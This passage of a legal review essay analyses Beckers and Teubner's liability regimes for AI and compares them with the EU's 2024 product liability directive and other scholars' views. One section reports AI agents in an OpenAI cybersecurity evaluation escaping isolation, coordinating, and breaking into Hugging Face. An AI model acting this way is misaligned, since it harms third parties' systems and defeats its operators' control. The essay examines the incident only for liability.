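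Beckers and Teubner devote about six of the German edition's 345 pages to delimiting the regimes and considering whether any should take priority. This is rather little for a scheme in which the choice of regime determines who pays.

Their broader defence is that the alternatives are worse. They concede that a uniform rule would adapt more easily to new risks. But it would need general clauses, which make outcomes hard to predict, and it would often hold the operator liable for risks that programmers, producers or a whole industry had created. Making every algorithm an e-person wouldn't help the victim of a crowd of algorithms, who would still have to find the responsible one. Separate rules for each technology could build on experience with existing law, but legislators would always lag behind new developments. Beckers and Teubner point out that ChatGPT reached the market while the EU was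 still drafting its AI Act, and that the Act's definition of an AI system did not fit it properly.

These are good reasons for having a few regimes rather than one or dozens, but they don't show that Beckers and Teubner have put the boundaries between them in the right places. The complaint about vague general clauses also applies to their own scheme, since "densely intertwined" would be a very vague phrase to put in a statute.

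ChatGPT, the newest of Beckers and Teubner's test cases, makes the problem more pressing. In the German edition's opening list of liability gaps, they mention generative AI both as a means of performing a contract, alongside robo-advisers, and as a partner in repeated exchanges where human and machine contributions blur. They can defend this because, on their account, the regime depends on how the technology is used. But a consultant who owes a client a report could use ChatGPT in either way. If the consultant has ChatGPT write the report, the consultant is the operator and pays for its mistakes. If the consultant and ChatGPT revise the text together through thirty drafts, the case begins to look like a hybrid, and under the Yale rules the producer pays first. Most real use falls somewhere between the two, and Beckers and Teubner's rules don't specify how much joint revision shifts liability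 from the consultant to OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). None of the critics has applied Beckers and Teubner's scheme to these events, so the test that follows is new.

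If California is right that OpenAI itself failed to take proper care, there is no responsibility gap. The three regimes matter only if OpenAI met its duties and the agents broke in anyway.

The attack by OpenAI's agents seems to fit Beckers and Teubner's definition of a crowd, because many interconnected algorithms caused harm together and no human took part in the harmful operations. But treating it as one would be absurd, since Hugging Face could then claim only from a fund, and OpenAI's competitors would help to pay for the attack. Beckers and Teubner justify the fund by the difficulty of finding anyone responsible in a swarm that arises from chance encounters, but these agents were all part of one company's evaluation.

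The order of the rules offers a possible solution. OpenAI delegated a task that required autonomous decisions, and breaking into someone else's systems is a clear candidate for a breach of duty. But the rule on vicarious liability refers to "an algorithm", so a court would have to treat 700 agents as one algorithm or hold OpenAI liable for each. The rule also requires conduct that a programmer could not foresee or explain, and California argues that the attack was foreseeable. A claimant could plead negligence and vicarious liability as alternatives, but would recover nothing if the attack was foreseeable and OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution.

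The rules could remove the first obstacle with a small change, by counting independent operators instead of algorithms to separate actants from crowds. OpenAI would then be liable for all its agents together, and the fund would still cover a crash involving many competing firms' programs.

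## The EU's revised product liability law: would strict or product liability be enough?

If one simple rule covered every case, nobody would need to sort cases into actants, hybrids and crowds. The EU has such a rule for some kinds of harm. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the EU published a correction in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

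The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) leaves products already on the market under the 1985 rules. However, the recitals in the Council's version, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, treat an AI system as newly marketed if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially. Many older systems will therefore probably come under the new rules in time.

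### What the directive covers

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book.

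Under the EU's revised product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which makes the responsibility gap smaller. Beckers and Teubner criticised product liability in 2023, before the EU adopted the directive.

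The revised law doesn't close the liability gap, because it still requires a defect. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. How much the defence helps AI companies will depend on what courts regard as the defect. If a robot mistook a child's dark coat for a shadow, nobody could have predicted that particular mistake, but the robot's engineers may have known that its vision was unreliable at dusk.

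The rules on proof help claimants. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once her claim is plausible the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule, such as a requirement to log its own operation. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. The Yale rules contain no similar help with proof, though the wrongly accused businesswoman in the newsroom example would badly need it.

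The European Union's directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, the destruction of private data, and losses that result from these, such as lost income. Only natural persons can claim. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss (financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property) do not trigger liability.

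Beckers and Teubner's four original test cases all fall outside this list. Li's company lost money on K1, investors lost money in the flash crash, and the newsroom and autocomplete cases concern reputations. None of the critics has pointed this out, and it helps both sides. The directive can't close the responsibility gap in the cases Beckers and Teubner use to prove it exists. But those cases are also weak evidence about physical injury, where the simpler rules work best.

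### The directive that the EU abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on non-contractual liability for AI. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason as "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and made it official on 6 October in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

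Beckers and Teubner lost little by this. The proposal would have made it easier to prove that somebody was at fault, but a victim would still have recovered nothing if everyone had been careful. The 2024 directive leaves contract and tort claims to national law unless they rest on a product's defectiveness. A member state could therefore still adopt vicarious liability for operators, but it could not make the product liability rules themselves stricter or milder except where the directive allows it.

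### Writers who want a simpler rule

Beckers and Teubner cite Christine Wendehorst's *Strict Liability for AI and other Emerging Technologies* and Andrea Bertolini's study for the European Parliament as support for strict liability. Both works came out in 2020 and defend an alternative to the three regimes, but they predate the joint book and don't discuss it. According to Beckers and Teubner, this position treats the algorithm as a mere tool of the people who use it. Bertolini's study may not fit that description well. Beckers and Teubner list it among works that favour one rule for all AI, but they also cite it for the phrase "ad hoc regulations" when they describe separate rules for each technology.

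Zech, who prepared an expert report on the subject for the German Jurists' Forum, was also writing before the book appeared, and gives a reason for strict liability that has nothing to do with tools. Little is known yet about learning systems, and strict liability can be a sensible way to steer a technology under uncertainty. A legislator who doesn't know which precautions work can make firms pay for the damage and leave them to find out which ones do.

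Gerhard Wagner argues that liability should follow control. Since the manufacturer decides how a system learns and when it receives updates, liability would fall mainly on the manufacturer. He would also judge an autonomous system by a standard of care made for systems, based on how well the system performs rather than how attentive its user was. Beckers and Teubner cite Wagner's *Robot, Inc.* (2019) when they complain that many authors rely exclusively on economic analysis. That paper predates their joint book, so it can't be a reply to it.

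The only recent contribution is Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), an American law journal article that also takes an economic approach. Herbosch argues against scholars who think AI is so unusual that tort law needs a new framework. The introduction cites several of them but not Beckers and Teubner, so this article too criticizes a general position that the book shares.

Herbosch argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products. In Herbosch's view, the real difficulties arise with very complex, opaque systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders, and small changes to existing law can deal with them. For example, courts already decide medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have helped the patient, and they could treat uncertain causation by AI the same way. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where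 an item departs from its design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. Herbosch would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

The comparison with medicine is a good answer to the claim that unclear causation is new. Treating the software's contribution as one uncertain cause among several would help the businesswoman, if a court could do so. But these changes help claimants who can point to a defect or to somebody's carelessness. They don't obviously help when everybody was careful and the software was as good as anyone could expect, which is the situation Beckers and Teubner designed their scheme for.

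### Is an uncompensated loss a gap at all?

Auer rejects an assumption that all these writers share with Beckers and Teubner, that an uncompensated loss is in itself a gap in liability. In her reply to Teubner's solo work, she cites the old maxim that an owner bears accidental losses. She defends it because people should perform their contracts carefully without being held back by the fear of liability. Outside contract, she considers gaps in liability typical, and politically intended, where damages would only shift a loss from one person to another.

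Besides stricter duties of care, Auer expects rules that place the burden of proof on the party in whose sphere the risk lies. She also agrees with Teubner that special strict liability for digital entities is not needed at present, though for a different reason. Teubner thinks the risk of autonomous decisions differs in kind from the risks that strict liability normally covers. Auer thinks that everyone still faces too much uncertainty and that this is a bad time for new liability statutes. Zech starts from the same uncertainty but draws the opposite conclusion.

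EU legislators disagree with Auer about physical injury. Their recitals describe liability without fault as the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production. But they leave pure economic loss to national law, which is much closer to her view.

Her argument is harder to accept where software has replaced a person, because Teubner's point about equal treatment then applies. If an imprudent investment by a human manager would have been a breach of contract, it is odd to call the client's loss an accident when software makes the same investment. Her argument is stronger where the algorithm does something no employee ever did, such as completing millions of search queries as people type, because the machine hasn't deprived victims of a claim they used to have.

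### Beckers and Teubner's case against strict liability

Beckers and Teubner think strict liability and product liability both treat an algorithm as a dangerous or defective object and ignore its decisions. They also object that strict liability normally excludes purely financial loss, and that it would make operators pay for lawful acts and so "open the floodgates to financial liability".

The last two objections can't both apply to the same statute. The objection that strict liability is too narrow applies only if it excludes financial loss, and the objection that it would allow a flood of claims applies only if it includes such loss. Beckers and Teubner could reply that this is a dilemma for their opponents, since strict liability would not help a client like Li if it excluded financial loss and would help him too much if it included it.

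Two invented cases show how much this matters. In the first, a restaurant's delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian, who has €50,000 in medical costs and lost wages. In the second, an investment firm's program puts a private client's savings into one company's shares, and the client loses €1 million. The restaurant, the firm and the makers of both systems all took proper care.

| Rule | Injury, €50,000 | Investment loss, €1 million |
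|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Manufacturer pays if the robot was defective | Nobody pays |
| Strict operator liability, injury and property only | Restaurant pays | Nobody pays |
| Strict operator liability, financial loss included | Restaurant pays | Firm pays, even if the investment was prudent |
| Vicarious liability | Restaurant pays if the robot's conduct breached a duty of care | Firm pays if the investment breached a duty of care |

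"Nobody pays" means only that the rule gives the client no claim. He might still have a claim under contract law if he could show that the firm itself breached a duty.

Beckers and Teubner are right about the investment. Suppose the program had chosen sensible portfolios for twenty clients, and each client had lost €1 million when the whole market fell. Under the broad version of strict liability, the firm would owe €20 million even though it had made no bad decisions, while the clients would keep their gains in good years. No firm would manage money on those terms. Under vicarious liability, the twenty clients would get nothing and the client with one share would get his €1 million, which seems right in both cases.

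They are much less persuasive about the robot. Suppose it was as safe as any robot could be and reacted as well as a careful human courier would have, but still hit the pedestrian. The directive probably gives her nothing, because the robot had no defect. Vicarious liability gives her nothing either, because the robot breached no duty. Only strict liability compensates her. The complaint that the restaurant then pays for a lawful act applies to strict liability in general, since its purpose is to make people pay for risks that the law permits. It also doesn't matter much to the pedestrian whether the robot made a bad decision or its brakes failed.

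Even when the robot does behave badly, vicarious liability is harder for her to establish than strict liability. She has to prove the breach, and under the Yale rules the robot's conduct must also be something that a programmer could not foresee or explain. If the manufacturer's tests had shown that such robots swerve into somebody about once in a million kilometres, the restaurant could argue that the accident was foreseeable.

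A legislature could combine strict operator liability for injury and property damage with vicarious liability for financial loss. The same rules would apply to cars and hospitals, which would avoid Beckers and Teubner's objection to separate rules for each industry. In injury cases, this would also be easier to apply than their three regimes, because a judge can tell physical injury from financial loss more easily than an actant from a hybrid. For financial and reputational harm, the judge would still need a way to handle cases like the newsroom and the flash crash.

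### Operator or manufacturer?

The table also shows that the rules make different parties liable. The European Union directive's list of liable parties starts with the manufacturer and continues with importers and others in the supply chain. A business that uses a robot is on the list only if it built the robot for its own use or substantially modified it. Under Beckers and Teubner's first regime, the operator alone is liable for the algorithm's wrong decision.

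Beckers and Teubner acknowledge that others find this unfair to the operator. They cite Pablo Sanz Bayón's work on robo-advisers and a European Parliament resolution of October 2020, both of which predate the joint book. On the opposing view, the responsible principals may also include the manufacturer and the "back-end operator", the firm that supplies updates and similar services in the background. Beckers and Teubner answer that the operator took on the risk of delegation, which these critics ignore.

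This is a good reason for the restaurant to pay, since it chose a robot over a courier, saves the courier's wages, and decides where and how often the robot goes out. It is a weaker reason for the manufacturer to pay nothing. Suppose the manufacturer updates the robot overnight and the robot hits the pedestrian the next morning. The restaurant agreed to delegate deliveries to the robot it bought, but it never saw the update and could not have judged it. An employer can train, instruct and dismiss a courier, while the restaurant can do little with its robot except stop using it.

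Beckers and Teubner make a similar argument themselves when they object that strict liability would hold operators liable for risks that others created. They would say that operators take a risk of their own when they decide to delegate. But the size of that risk depends largely on the quality of the robot, which the manufacturer controls.

In the EU, Beckers and Teubner's rule could not protect the manufacturer of a defective robot. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can send updates keeps control of the product, is liable for defects in the software it supplies, and can't exclude this liability by contract. The pedestrian could sue the restaurant under vicarious liability and the manufacturer under the directive. Beckers and Teubner accept that product liability continues to apply, so the disagreement is about financial losses and bad decisions that don't come from a defect.

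For those, the operator's exclusive liability is tolerable between businesses. An investment firm can test a program before buying it, insure itself, and negotiate a contract under which the developer shares the losses. A pensioner who lets an AI assistant sell her furniture online can do none of this. If the assistant describes a copy as an antique, she alone owes the buyer damages, even though the developer could spread the cost over millions of customers. Wagner's principle would put at least part of that loss on the developer.

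Delegation doesn't settle who should be liable when the person who delegates is also the victim. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people exposed to it without a choice, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved. Beckers and Teubner's rule is designed for harm to someone other than the operator. If a woman uses an investment app to manage her savings and it loses them through a decision that no prudent manager would have made, she may be both the principal and the injured party. Whether she can claim from the app's provider depends on which of them is the operator, and Beckers and Teubner treat user and operator as one role. If she is the operator, she bears the loss herself, which is the outcome Auer favours.
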